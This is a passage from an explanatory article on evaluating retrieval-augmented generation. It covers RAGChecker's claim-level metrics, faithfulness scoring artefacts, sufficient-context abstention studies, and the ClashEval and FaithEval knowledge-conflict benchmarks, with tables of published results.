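| Self-knowledge | Unsupported but correct claims | $\lvert C \setminus S\rvert / \lvert M\rvert$ |
| Noise sensitivity | Supported but incorrect claims | $\lvert S \setminus C\rvert / \lvert M\rvert$ |

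Ru and colleagues report noise sensitivity separately for relevant and irrelevant passages. A passage is relevant if it supports at least one claim in the reference answer.

RAGChecker splits the reference answer into claims too, and finds those that the passages support. Context utilisation is the share of these claims that also appear in the model's answer. A lower share means the model left out more of them, which RefChecker does not measure.

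Suppose someone asks for a short history and description of the (invented) Tarn Bridge, and the search returns three passages:

> **A.** The Tarn Bridge, designed by Ada Cole, opened in 1932. It is 400 metres long, cost £3 million and has a plaque to the workers who built it.
>
> **B.** A flood closed the Tarn Bridge in 1953, and it reopened in 1954. Engineers replaced its deck in 1988. It carries two lanes of traffic.
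>
> **C.** Drivers pay a toll to cross the Tarn Bridge.

The reference answer has ten claims. Passages A and B support seven of them: the designer, the opening year, the length, the lanes, the flood, the reopening and the new deck. They don't support the other three, which are that the bridge is a steel arch, that it cost £2 million and that crossing is free. Passage C supports none of the ten, so it is irrelevant by RAGChecker's definition.

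The model's answer also has ten claims:

| Claim in the model's answer | Passage that supports it | In the reference answer? | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, opening year, length, lanes and flood (five claims) | A or B | Yes | Faithfulness |
| The bridge is a steel arch | None | Yes | Self-knowledge |
| It cost £3 million | A | No | Faithfulness; relevant noise sensitivity |
| It has a plaque to its workers | A | No | Faithfulness; relevant noise sensitivity |
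| Drivers pay a toll | C | No | Faithfulness; irrelevant noise sensitivity |
| The king opened it | None | No | Hallucination |

Faithfulness is 80%, self-knowledge 10% and hallucination 10%. These three always add up to 100%. Noise sensitivity is 20% for relevant passages and 10% for irrelevant ones. The answer includes five of the seven reference claims that the passages support, so context utilisation is 71%. Six of the answer's ten claims are correct, so precision is 60%.

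RAGChecker counts the claim about the plaque as incorrect, even though it is true, because the reference answer leaves it out. If passage A hadn't mentioned the plaque either, the claim would have counted as a hallucination. Ru and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics don't separate neutral claims from contradicted ones, so "incorrect" means only that a claim is not in the reference answer.

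The comparison with the passages also merges contradicted claims with unmentioned ones. LatticeFlow AI's *RAG Hallucination*, a vendor's guide to the metric, gives the example of a model that puts ABB's 2023 return on equity at 21.4% when the figure in the retrieved text is 28.6%. That claim contradicts its source, but the metric puts it in the same category as the claim that the king opened the bridge, which no passage mentions.

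### Eight systems and 4,162 questions

Ru and colleagues combined two retrievers with four models. BM25, an older method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while E5-Mistral compares vectors, as the original RAG system did. Each model received the top 20 passages, each 300 tokens long. The 4,162 questions came from public collections in ten domains, including finance, biomedicine, novels and technology. One lifestyle question is whether a day-old peanut butter sandwich is safe to eat.

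Most of these collections had only short answers, so Ru and colleagues used GPT-4 to expand them for seven of the ten domains, about four fifths of the questions. They kept an expanded answer only if RefChecker found support for every claim in it. GPT-4 was also one of the four models tested, and it may have scored higher because the reference answers contained details and wording it tends to choose.

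To validate the metrics, ten annotators compared 280 pairs of answers, with two people judging each pair. The difference in RAGChecker's overall score between the two answers correlated at 0.62 with the annotators' overall preference. The two annotators' judgements correlated with each other at 0.70. The best competing score, the Ragas toolkit's measure of similarity to the reference answer, reached 0.48. For correctness alone, RAGChecker reached 0.50.

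This is good evidence for the overall score, but the annotators saw critiques in which GPT-4 had compared each answer with the reference answer. This may have made their judgements agree more with any metric based on the same comparison. The test also didn't cover the separate measures of hallucination, self-knowledge and noise sensitivity. Ragas's faithfulness score, which compares an answer only with the passages, had a correlation of 0.08 with overall preference.

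### What better retrieval changed

The passages E5-Mistral retrieved supported 83.5% of the reference claims, compared with 74.0% for BM25. The table shows how each model's answers changed from BM25 to E5-Mistral, averaged over the ten domains.

| Model | Faithfulness | Hallucination | Self-knowledge | Relevant noise | Irrelevant noise | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.9 → 92.9% | 8.7 → 5.7% | 3.4 → 1.4% | 26.2 → 28.9% | 4.1 → 3.5% | 61.0 → 62.0% |
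| Llama 3 70B | 93.2 → 95.9% | 5.1 → 3.3% | 1.7 → 0.8% | 30.4 → 31.7% | 5.3 → 4.3% | 59.1 → 60.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.4 → 92.7% | 9.8 → 6.6% | 1.8 → 0.8% | 31.3 → 33.5% | 6.1 → 5.5% | 52.1 → 53.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 92.0 → 95.2% | 6.2 → 4.0% | 1.8 → 0.8% | 34.3 → 36.5% | 5.8 → 5.1% | 52.5 → 53.1% |

Faithfulness rose by three to five points, but precision rose by less than two. For GPT-4, hallucination fell by 3.0 points while relevant noise sensitivity rose by 2.7, so these changes nearly cancelled out. A developer who tracked only faithfulness would have overestimated how much more accurate the answers had become.

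The self-knowledge column gives the share of claims that match the reference answer but have no support in the passages. With BM25, 12.1% of GPT-4's claims had no support in the passages, and more than a quarter of those matched the reference answer. The share of unsupported claims that are true is probably higher, since the reference answers leave things out.

Retrieving more passages had much the same effect as retrieving better ones. In a smaller test with three systems and three domains, Ru and colleagues increased the number of passages from 5 to 20. Faithfulness rose from 88.1% to 92.2%, and noise sensitivity rose from 34.0% to 35.4%. The overall score, which combines precision with the share of reference claims that the answer includes, rose from 51.7 to 53.4.

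### Why correct and incorrect claims rise together

A 300-token passage rarely contains only the fact needed to answer the question. Passage A gives the bridge's designer and length, but also the wrong cost. A model that takes the designer and length from the passage is likely to repeat the cost too, because nothing in the passage marks it as wrong. Ru and colleagues conclude that models tend to trust a relevant passage as a whole and largely ignore an irrelevant one, which fits the wide gap between the two noise columns.

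Answers can also get longer. On the finance questions, Llama 3 70B produced about ten claims per answer with BM25 and twelve with E5-Mistral. Multiplying these counts by the average rates gives an increase from roughly 5.4 to 6.7 correct claims per answer, and from about 3.4 to 4.2 incorrect claims from relevant passages. Some of the additional claims were outside the reference answer.

Part of the increase in relevant noise probably comes from the way RAGChecker sorts claims. A better retriever returns more passages that count as relevant, so an incorrect claim is more likely to appear in one of them, even if the model would have made it anyway. The sum of the two noise columns increases less, by 0.3 to 2.1 points.

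Incomplete reference answers also inflate the noise figures. On 71 questions about AI research papers, RAGChecker counted between 42% and 55% of claims as incorrect material from relevant passages. Answers to these questions contained as many as 20 claims, and a good survey of prior work can mention papers that another good survey omits. Some of the claims counted as noise were surely correct but missing from the reference answer, like the one about the plaque.

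The trade-off remained when Ru and colleagues told the models more explicitly to stay faithful and pick out the relevant information. Context utilisation rose from 59.2% to 63.7%, but noise sensitivity also rose, from 35.4% to 38.1%.

Shuster and colleagues found more hallucination with 25 documents than with five, which seems to conflict with these results. At least some of the difference comes from the definitions, because RAGChecker counts an error copied from a passage as noise sensitivity, not hallucination.

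### Later tests

The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the same pattern appeared in a later study. In *Bridging the Question-Answer Gap in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Vake, Vičič and Tošić (2026) ran RAGChecker on six datasets with the model Mistral NeMo. Their retriever matches a user's question against questions that a language model has written in advance for each passage. The better retrieval reduced hallucination and raised context utilisation, but also raised relevant noise sensitivity.

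Adding more passages doesn't always improve the answer overall. In *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), performance on private scientific documents peaked at three passages in one field and five in another, then declined. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) offers a reason. Each question has only a few relevant passages, so a longer list is more likely to include them but also contains a larger share of irrelevant text. The best number therefore depends on the collection, and RAGChecker's gains at 20 passages may not carry over to other collections.

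Tests of the metrics have had mixed results. *RAG-Zeval* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.495 with human judgements of correctness when a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model does RAGChecker's checking, almost exactly the original figure. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) used 96 questions in French about the telecoms company Orange's business. RAGChecker's overall metrics correlated very strongly with human scores, but metrics that only compare an answer with the passages correlated weakly. Brabant points out that a test of one system can mislead, because a metric that measured only question difficulty would also correlate with answer quality.

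RAGChecker did worst in the test with the newest models. In *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected answers from eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 320 questions. RAGChecker's correlation with human judgements of completeness was 0.42 on questions with a definite answer and 0.17 on open-ended questions, where many different answers are acceptable. A metric that depends on one reference answer would be expected to do worse on open-ended questions. For whether the passages supported the claims, which doesn't require a reference answer, the correlation was 0.28 on definite questions and 0.56 on open-ended ones. Choi and colleagues' own metric did better throughout, but it had an advantage because the human annotators had followed its procedure.

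### A faithfulness score that rewards having no context

RAGChecker's faithfulness score counts only the claims that the retrieved passages support. In other software, "faithfulness" is a score that counts every claim the passages don't contradict, and the two scores can rank systems in opposite orders.

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 biomedical questions. GPT-4o mini wrote answers from ten passages and also judged the answers. For comparison, it answered the same questions without passages.

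| Condition | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|
| Five retrieval methods | 0.893–0.902 | 0.658–0.701 |
| No context | 0.978 | 0.287 |

Taken at face value, the model was most faithful to the retrieved text when there was none. Bal and Puhan recognise this as an artefact of the evaluation library they used, DeepEval. According to DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, a claim counts as truthful if it doesn't contradict any facts in the retrieved context. If $E$, $N$ and $K$ are the numbers of entailed, neutral and contradicted claims, the score is

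$$\frac{E+N}{E+N+K}.$$

Without passages, every claim is neutral, so the score should be exactly 1. The missing 0.022 presumably comes from mistakes by the judge.

Ragas' *Faithfulness* divides only the supported claims by the total, as RAGChecker does:

$$\frac{E}{E+N+K}.$$

This score would have shown the difference, because an answer written without passages has no supported claims and scores 0. Suppose an answer written from passages has eight entailed claims, one neutral and one contradicted. It scores 0.9 by DeepEval's formula and 0.8 by Ragas's. An answer with ten claims and no passages scores 1.0 by DeepEval's formula and 0 by Ragas's.

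DeepEval has an option that stops ambiguous claims from counting as faithful, but it is off by default. According to the documentation, a true claim missing from the retrieved text counts as unfaithful, but this doesn't follow from the default definition.

The artefact also casts doubt on the scores with retrieval. A faithfulness of about 0.90 means that the judge found roughly a tenth of the claims in conflict with the passages. It doesn't measure how many of the other claims the passages supported, so it can't establish Bal and Puhan's conclusion that their prompt reliably suppressed hallucination.

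Answer relevancy did differ between the two conditions, but it measures whether a reply addresses the question, not whether its claims are supported or true. The low score without context may also reflect the prompt, which instructed GPT-4o mini to rely only on the retrieved documents and to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if they were not enough. Following that instruction would have led to a low relevancy score even if the model could have answered correctly.

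The biomedical questions came with reference answers, so RAGChecker's second comparison was also possible. When there are no passages, RAGChecker counts every correct claim as self-knowledge and every other claim as hallucination. Reporting both rates alongside the share of refusals would have shown how much GPT-4o mini could answer correctly from memory.

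## Sufficient Context: passages that are relevant but do not contain the answer

Telling a model to report insufficient evidence, as Bal and Puhan did with GPT-4o mini, helps only if the model can recognise when the passages lack the answer. RefChecker did not test this, because its noisy passages always included one with the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the passages held enough information to answer them, then compared how models responded in the two groups.

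### What counts as sufficient

A question $Q$ and a context $C$ have sufficient context if some answer exists that would be plausible given the context:

$$\text{sufficient}(Q, C) \iff \exists A' \text{ such that } A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given } C.$$

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error code its name. One passage places the room at CERN, so it is sufficient. Another explains that a 404 error means the server can't find a page. This second passage is insufficient because it doesn't mention a laboratory, though a search engine could easily rank it highly.

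The CERN story is widely regarded as a myth, but the first passage would still count as sufficient. By definition, context is sufficient if it provides an answer, and whether that answer is false is a separate problem.

An entailment check tests whether the passages support a particular answer, while a sufficiency check needs no answer in advance, so software can run it before the model has written anything. If the passages entail some answer, the context is sufficient. But a sufficient context may not entail the answer on the researchers' answer sheet, for instance because the sheet refers to a different person with the same name. When the context is insufficient, the passages do not entail any full answer. A correct full answer would then be neutral against the passages, which RAGChecker calls self-knowledge.

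Joren and colleagues apply the definition more strictly than its wording suggests. If the question is which country Ali lives in and the only context is that he lives in Paris, they call the context insufficient because he might live in Paris, Texas, even though most readers would find "France" plausible. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

### Sorting the questions automatically

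Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, marking whether each context was sufficient to answer its question. They chose difficult cases, in which the context often named the subject of the question without answering it. Of the programs they tried, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reproduced the labels best, using a prompt that asked it to break the question into smaller ones, answer each from the context and then decide whether the context was sufficient.

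In the prompt's one worked example, the question is when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According to the context, the British Railways Board published the book and operated from 1963 to 2001. Together, these facts are sufficient to answer the question.

| Method | Needs the correct answer? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example | No | 93.0% |
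| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | No | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without an example | No | 87.0% |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% |
| Searching the context for the correct answer | Yes | 80.9% |

With only 115 cases, the true accuracy of the best rater could plausibly lie anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

Joren and colleagues used this rater on three sets of questions:

- **FreshQA (452 questions)** asks about facts that change over time. The context came from web pages that the dataset's creators had chosen to support the answers.
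- **MuSiQue (500 questions)** requires combining two to four facts, and supplies 20 snippets of text with each question.
- **HotpotQA (500 questions)** draws on Wikipedia. Joren and colleagues retrieved five passages for each question.

The rater found sufficient context for 77% of the FreshQA questions but only about 45% of those in the other two sets. The FreshQA web pages were picked by hand but still left more than a fifth of the questions unsettled.

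### Did passages make models abstain less?

"Sufficient Context" classified each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination, and counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, whether or not the passages supported it. A program searched each response for the reference answer, and a language model judged the responses without a clear match.

Adding passages made the models answer more questions correctly. It also made them abstain less:

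| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Joren and colleagues suggest that any context makes a model more confident, and so more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline.

The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Joren and colleagues don't name the question set, but it is probably FreshQA, where they also report that Gemini abstained on 100% of questions without passages. The second column can't cover all of FreshQA, though. Their accuracy figures imply that Claude answered about 64% of the FreshQA questions correctly with passages, so it couldn't have abstained on 52% of them. That column may describe only the questions with insufficient context.

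A drop in abstention does harm only where wrong answers replace abstentions. It is sensible for a model to decline questions about recent facts when it has no documents, as Gemini did, and to answer them once it has the documents.

Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without context and 66.1% with insufficient context. They don't name the question set, and questions that lack sufficient passages may be harder than the rest, so the passages may not explain the whole increase.

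The 115 hand-labelled cases show more clearly what models do when the answer is missing, because the results don't depend on the automatic rater. S means the 63 cases with sufficient context, and I means the 52 with insufficient context.

| Model | Correct, S | Abstained, S | Wrong, S | Correct, I | Abstained, I | Wrong, I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
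| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All five models abstained far more often when the context was insufficient, but they still answered between 15% and 40% of those questions incorrectly. Each answer changes a model's rate by about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

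An earlier version of the paper also tests Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B on the same MuSiQue questions with and without passages. With passages, its abstentions fell from 76.4% to 53.6%. Correct answers rose by 16.8 points and wrong answers by 6.0, so about three quarters of the lost abstentions became correct answers. Mistral 7B's wrong answers fell slightly on MuSiQue and by 16 points on HotpotQA.

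### Correct answers without sufficient context, and errors with it

The stronger models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the rater judged the context insufficient. Joren and colleagues think parametric memory explains most of these correct answers, but some remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without passages.

Some of these were lucky guesses. A model that guesses has a 50% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question or a question about which of two bands has more members. In other cases the context supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. For a question about what role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in *Married... with Children*, the context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the role has to come from the model's training. A passage can also help a model guess what the user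 meant by an ambiguous question.

The rater's mistakes account for some, perhaps much, of the rest. On the hand-labelled questions with insufficient context, models were right only 8% to 23% of the time. Those questions may have been harder, but the rater could also have marked some usable contexts as insufficient, especially in MuSiQue, where the facts are spread across several snippets.

Errors with sufficient context have other causes. In some cases the source disagreed with the reference answer, so a model that followed the source was marked wrong. In others the model found the facts but failed to combine them or do the arithmetic. Joren and colleagues could not determine the cause of a substantial number of errors.

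### Deciding when to let the model answer

The simplest remedy would be to withhold the answer whenever the context is insufficient. That would also throw away all the correct answers in that group. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer, a method they call selective generation:

1. The model generates an answer and a probability $p$ that the answer is correct. For Gemini and GPT-4o, the prompt asks for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each. For open models, software samples 20 answers and asks the model five times whether the answer is right.
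2. FLAMe labels the context sufficient ($s = 1$) or insufficient ($s = 0$).
3. A logistic regression, trained on questions with known answers, combines the two into an estimate that the answer is correct:

$$f(p, s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 p + w_2 s)}}.$$

4. The system shows the answer if $f(p, s)$ is above a chosen threshold, and otherwise abstains.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. It usually raises selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. A high threshold might suit a hospital, and a low one might suit a brainstorming tool.

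Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Sixty have sufficient context, and it gets 48 of those right. The other 40 have insufficient context, and it gets 16 of those right, including eight of the ten it answers most confidently.

| Rule | Answered | Correct | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 64 | 100% | 64% |
| Answer only with sufficient context | 60 | 48 | 60% | 80% |
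| Also answer the ten most confident of the rest | 70 | 56 | 70% | 80% |

The last rule is as accurate as the second and gives eight more correct answers.

The method raised selective accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points over confidence alone for Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Gemma. The gain depended on the model, the questions and the threshold. On HotpotQA, it was more than 10 points for Gemma when the system answered only the safest questions, and more than 5 for Gemini at about 70% coverage. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18.4% of questions right, the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero.

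The method may work less well on questions that need several facts, because FLAMe processes the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole context sufficient if any one chunk is. If half of the evidence is in one chunk and half in another, FLAMe could label both chunks insufficient, much as RT4CHART's first pass missed support spread over several sentences.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

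Joren and colleagues also tried to teach Mistral 7B to say "I don't know" by fine-tuning it (training it further) on 2,000 questions with their contexts. One version of the training data kept the correct answer to every question. Two others replaced 20% of the answers with "I don't know", one for randomly chosen questions and the other for questions with insufficient context.

| Mistral 7B on MuSiQue, with passages | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
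|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| All correct answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| "I don't know" for random questions | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know" for insufficient context | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

All three versions abstained less than the original model, probably partly because of how Joren and colleagues selected them. Training was unstable, so they saved the model at two points and kept the copy with more correct answers, which favours a model that always attempts an answer.

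Other training methods have made models abstain more often, but on answerable questions too. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5 3B that its developers had fine-tuned to refuse when documents don't support an answer. It correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for Qwen2.5 3B, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

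### Retrieval and abstention in newer models

The models that Joren and colleagues tested date from 2024. Two larger studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether retrieval reduces abstention.

Thakur and colleagues built their test from the wiki of the video game *Minecraft*. Models could search only the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, but 300 of the 1,000 questions were about things added to it later. One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The retrieved pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, so they are closely related to the question but don't contain the answer, which is four.

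Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained, answering that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor does not exist and so provides zero points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, because a page that predates an item can't show that the item doesn't exist. Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B answered eight points.

The tests covered 27 models, 13 of them both with and without "thinking", the step-by-step text that a reasoning model generates before its final answer. In a third condition, models that judged their passages insufficient could request up to two more rounds of search. The figures are averages over all 40 combinations of model and thinking setting.

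| | No retrieval | One round | Up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correctly abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: gave another unsupported answer | about 50% | about 30% | about 36% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One round of retrieval significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 combinations and significantly lowered it in none. Correct abstention rose from 3.7% to 71.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 43.0% to 70.3% for GPT-5 mini. Most models also attempted more of the answerable questions, so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything.

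Further searching undid part of the gain and barely increased accuracy. After one round, GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After more searching, it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. The extra rounds added both more text and a new prompt to judge whether the context was sufficient, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But models also abstained less often when given ten passages instead of five in a single round.

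Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that models abstained less when they had access to search. Half of the 1,188 test questions have no proper answer, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" and "How many eggs do tigers lay?" With search, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while abstention on the other half fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The 12.8% fall they report is relative to the abstention rate without search.

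The drop in abstention is probably smaller than even seven points. The nine models' individual scores without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%, and Hermes3-3B, a small model, accounts for more than half of the remaining drop. Without it, abstention falls by only 2.5 points. The two reasoning models changed little. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 52.3% to 49.2%, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking from 53.3% to 51.2%.

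The kind of question probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. The wording of a question about who won a tournament in 2030 is enough to show that nobody knows the answer, so passages can only distract the model. The wording of the copper armor question doesn't show that it is unanswerable, but the retrieved list of armors does by leaving out copper. Joren and colleagues used answerable questions, which their models often declined without passages, so retrieval had more abstentions to remove.

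Both 2026 studies found that models abstain less often when they search more. Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit to as many as 19 searches. It abstained less as the limit rose, but its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches.

Abstention also depends on what the search returns. Models abstained on unanswerable questions 89% to 99% of the time when all the relevant retrieved documents indicated that the question had no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when they all appeared to support an answer. Questions that people have already described as unanswerable may be easier to recognise, which could explain part of this gap. Xie and colleagues therefore added ten documents to the collection for every question, each indicating that the question had no answer, and abstention rose by only 3.6 points. Changing the prompt to encourage abstention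 raised it more, by 10 to 13 points, and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

### Does reasoning help?

Without retrieval, reasoning tends to make models worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and often invented missing details in incomplete maths problems. The text they generated before answering contained more expressions of doubt, yet they still gave definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes the same mismatch. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards definite correct answers.

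In the Minecraft test, turning thinking on without retrieval significantly lowered correct abstention for eight of the 13 models and raised it for none. In most of the lost abstentions, the model denied the question's premise instead. This result depends on counting those denials as failures, although the prompt never mentioned that the game might contain newer items. If denials count as abstentions, the finding changes, but the benefit of retrieval remains.

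With one round of retrieval, thinking raised the rate of correct abstention for five of the six Qwen3 models, by as much as 28 points, and left the sixth almost unchanged. It lowered the rate for the other seven models, including all the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. Qwen3.5 27B's rate fell from 36.0% to 15.6%, although the model was among the most accurate on answerable questions. Newer models were not better at abstaining across the 27 models, nor were larger ones across the 20 open-weight models.

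These reasoning models abstained more with one round of retrieval than with none, so the drop in abstention that Joren and colleagues reported is not a general rule. But most of the newest systems tested were small or mid-sized, and the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

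## ClashEval and FaithEval: passages that conflict with what the model remembers

Joren and colleagues tested passages that lack the answer to a question. A passage can also contain a wrong answer when the model remembers the right one. Researchers call a clash between a text and parametric memory a knowledge conflict, and they usually create one in three steps:

1. Ask the model a question without context and record its answer.
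2. Alter a passage so that it supports a different answer.
3. Ask again with the altered passage in the prompt, and see which answer the model gives.

Because the passage and the model's memory now disagree, the answer usually reveals which one it came from.

### Entity substitution

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts by changing the answers in passages. They took questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, and used a program to replace every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

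They counted only questions that the model answered correctly from the unaltered passage. If $p_o$ is the share of these on which it still gives the original answer after the swap, and $p_s$ is the share on which it gives the substitute, the memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a text generator, on NaturalQuestions. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never come up in training, so the answers that competed with the passage were mostly ones T5 had recently learned. On questions from the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

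T5 had also learned to ignore passages, because many of its training passages did not contain the answer. Less relevant training passages raised the ratio. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) likewise found that models trained with a good retriever rarely relied on memory.

The swaps were also crude. For example, a passage about 1917 that names Taiwan gives a reader good reason to doubt it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) attributes models' early tendency to keep their remembered answers to this crudeness, citing later work in which models readily accepted false evidence that was coherent and convincing.

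### ClashEval: how wrong can a passage be?

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected about 1,300 questions on drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and locations, each with a document that contains the answer. They then introduced errors of different sizes into the documents. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by ten factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so that "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

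One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the source gives as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document and 30 mg with it. It answered 45 mg when the document gave 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

The first three columns of figures cover conflicts in which the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, and the last column covers the reverse.

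| Model | Adopted the false value | Kept its correct answer | Gave neither | Adopted a correct value when memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 84.1% |

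ClashEval's headline claim, that models override their own correct knowledge with false retrieved content more than 60% of the time, applies only to the two OpenAI models. Claude Opus resisted far more false values than GPT-4o and accepted correct ones just as often, so a model can resist errors in documents without ignoring the documents altogether.

Models adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth. At the same degree of error, Claude Opus adopted false values 30% less often than GPT-4o. The comical names were therefore the least dangerous alterations, and models are more likely to adopt a smaller error, such as a dose 1.5 times too high.

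Wu and colleagues also measured the model's confidence, as the average probability of the tokens in the answer it gave without a document. For every ten-point rise in confidence, adoption of the document's value fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the domain, so even a very confident model often adopted the document's value.

ClashEval uses this pattern to build a simple correction. It ranks the probability of the remembered answer among all remembered answers, ranks the probability of the answer given with the document among all answers given with documents, and keeps whichever answer ranks higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but these figures give equal weight to conflicts where the document is right and conflicts where it is wrong. Adoption of false values fell from 61% to 21%, while wrongly keeping a remembered answer rose from 4% to 17%. The correction would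 therefore cause more errors than it prevents if documents were wrong in fewer than about a quarter of conflicts.

Judging by GPT-4o's results, documents are still worth supplying as long as fewer than about 60% of them are wrong. The model answered 46.7% of the questions correctly without a document and 94.1% with a correct one. With a false one it would get roughly 15% right, which is the share it knows multiplied by how often it keeps its answer. Some of the reference answers are doubtful. One printed example gives the Olympic record for skating 10,000 metres as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of more than 700 kilometres an hour.

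### FaithEval: missing, conflicting and false answers

ClashEval's standard prompt only told models to use the retrieved text. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, told 18 models to answer "using only the information provided in the context". Their 4,900 questions form three tasks:

- **Unanswerable (2,400 questions).** GPT-4o rewrote a passage to remove the answer. One question compares carpooling and transit in Dallas in 2009, but the passage has figures only for 2015. The prompt asks for the reply "unknown" when the information is missing.
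- **Inconsistent (1,500).** The prompt contains a passage and a near copy that supports another answer, such as two names for the tiger in *Life of Pi*. It asks for the reply "conflict" when the information disagrees.
- **Counterfactual (1,000).** GPT-4o wrote a passage in support of a wrong option in a multiple-choice science question for schoolchildren. In one, tree branches float because wood is magnetic. The false option counts as correct, and the prompt contains no warning.

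The first two columns of the table show accuracy. The other columns show how the 18 models rank on the science questions, first without a passage and then with the false one.

| Model | Unanswerable | Inconsistent | Rank, no passage | Rank, false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 94.4% | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 93.2% | 1 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.8% | 85.5% | 2 | 18 |
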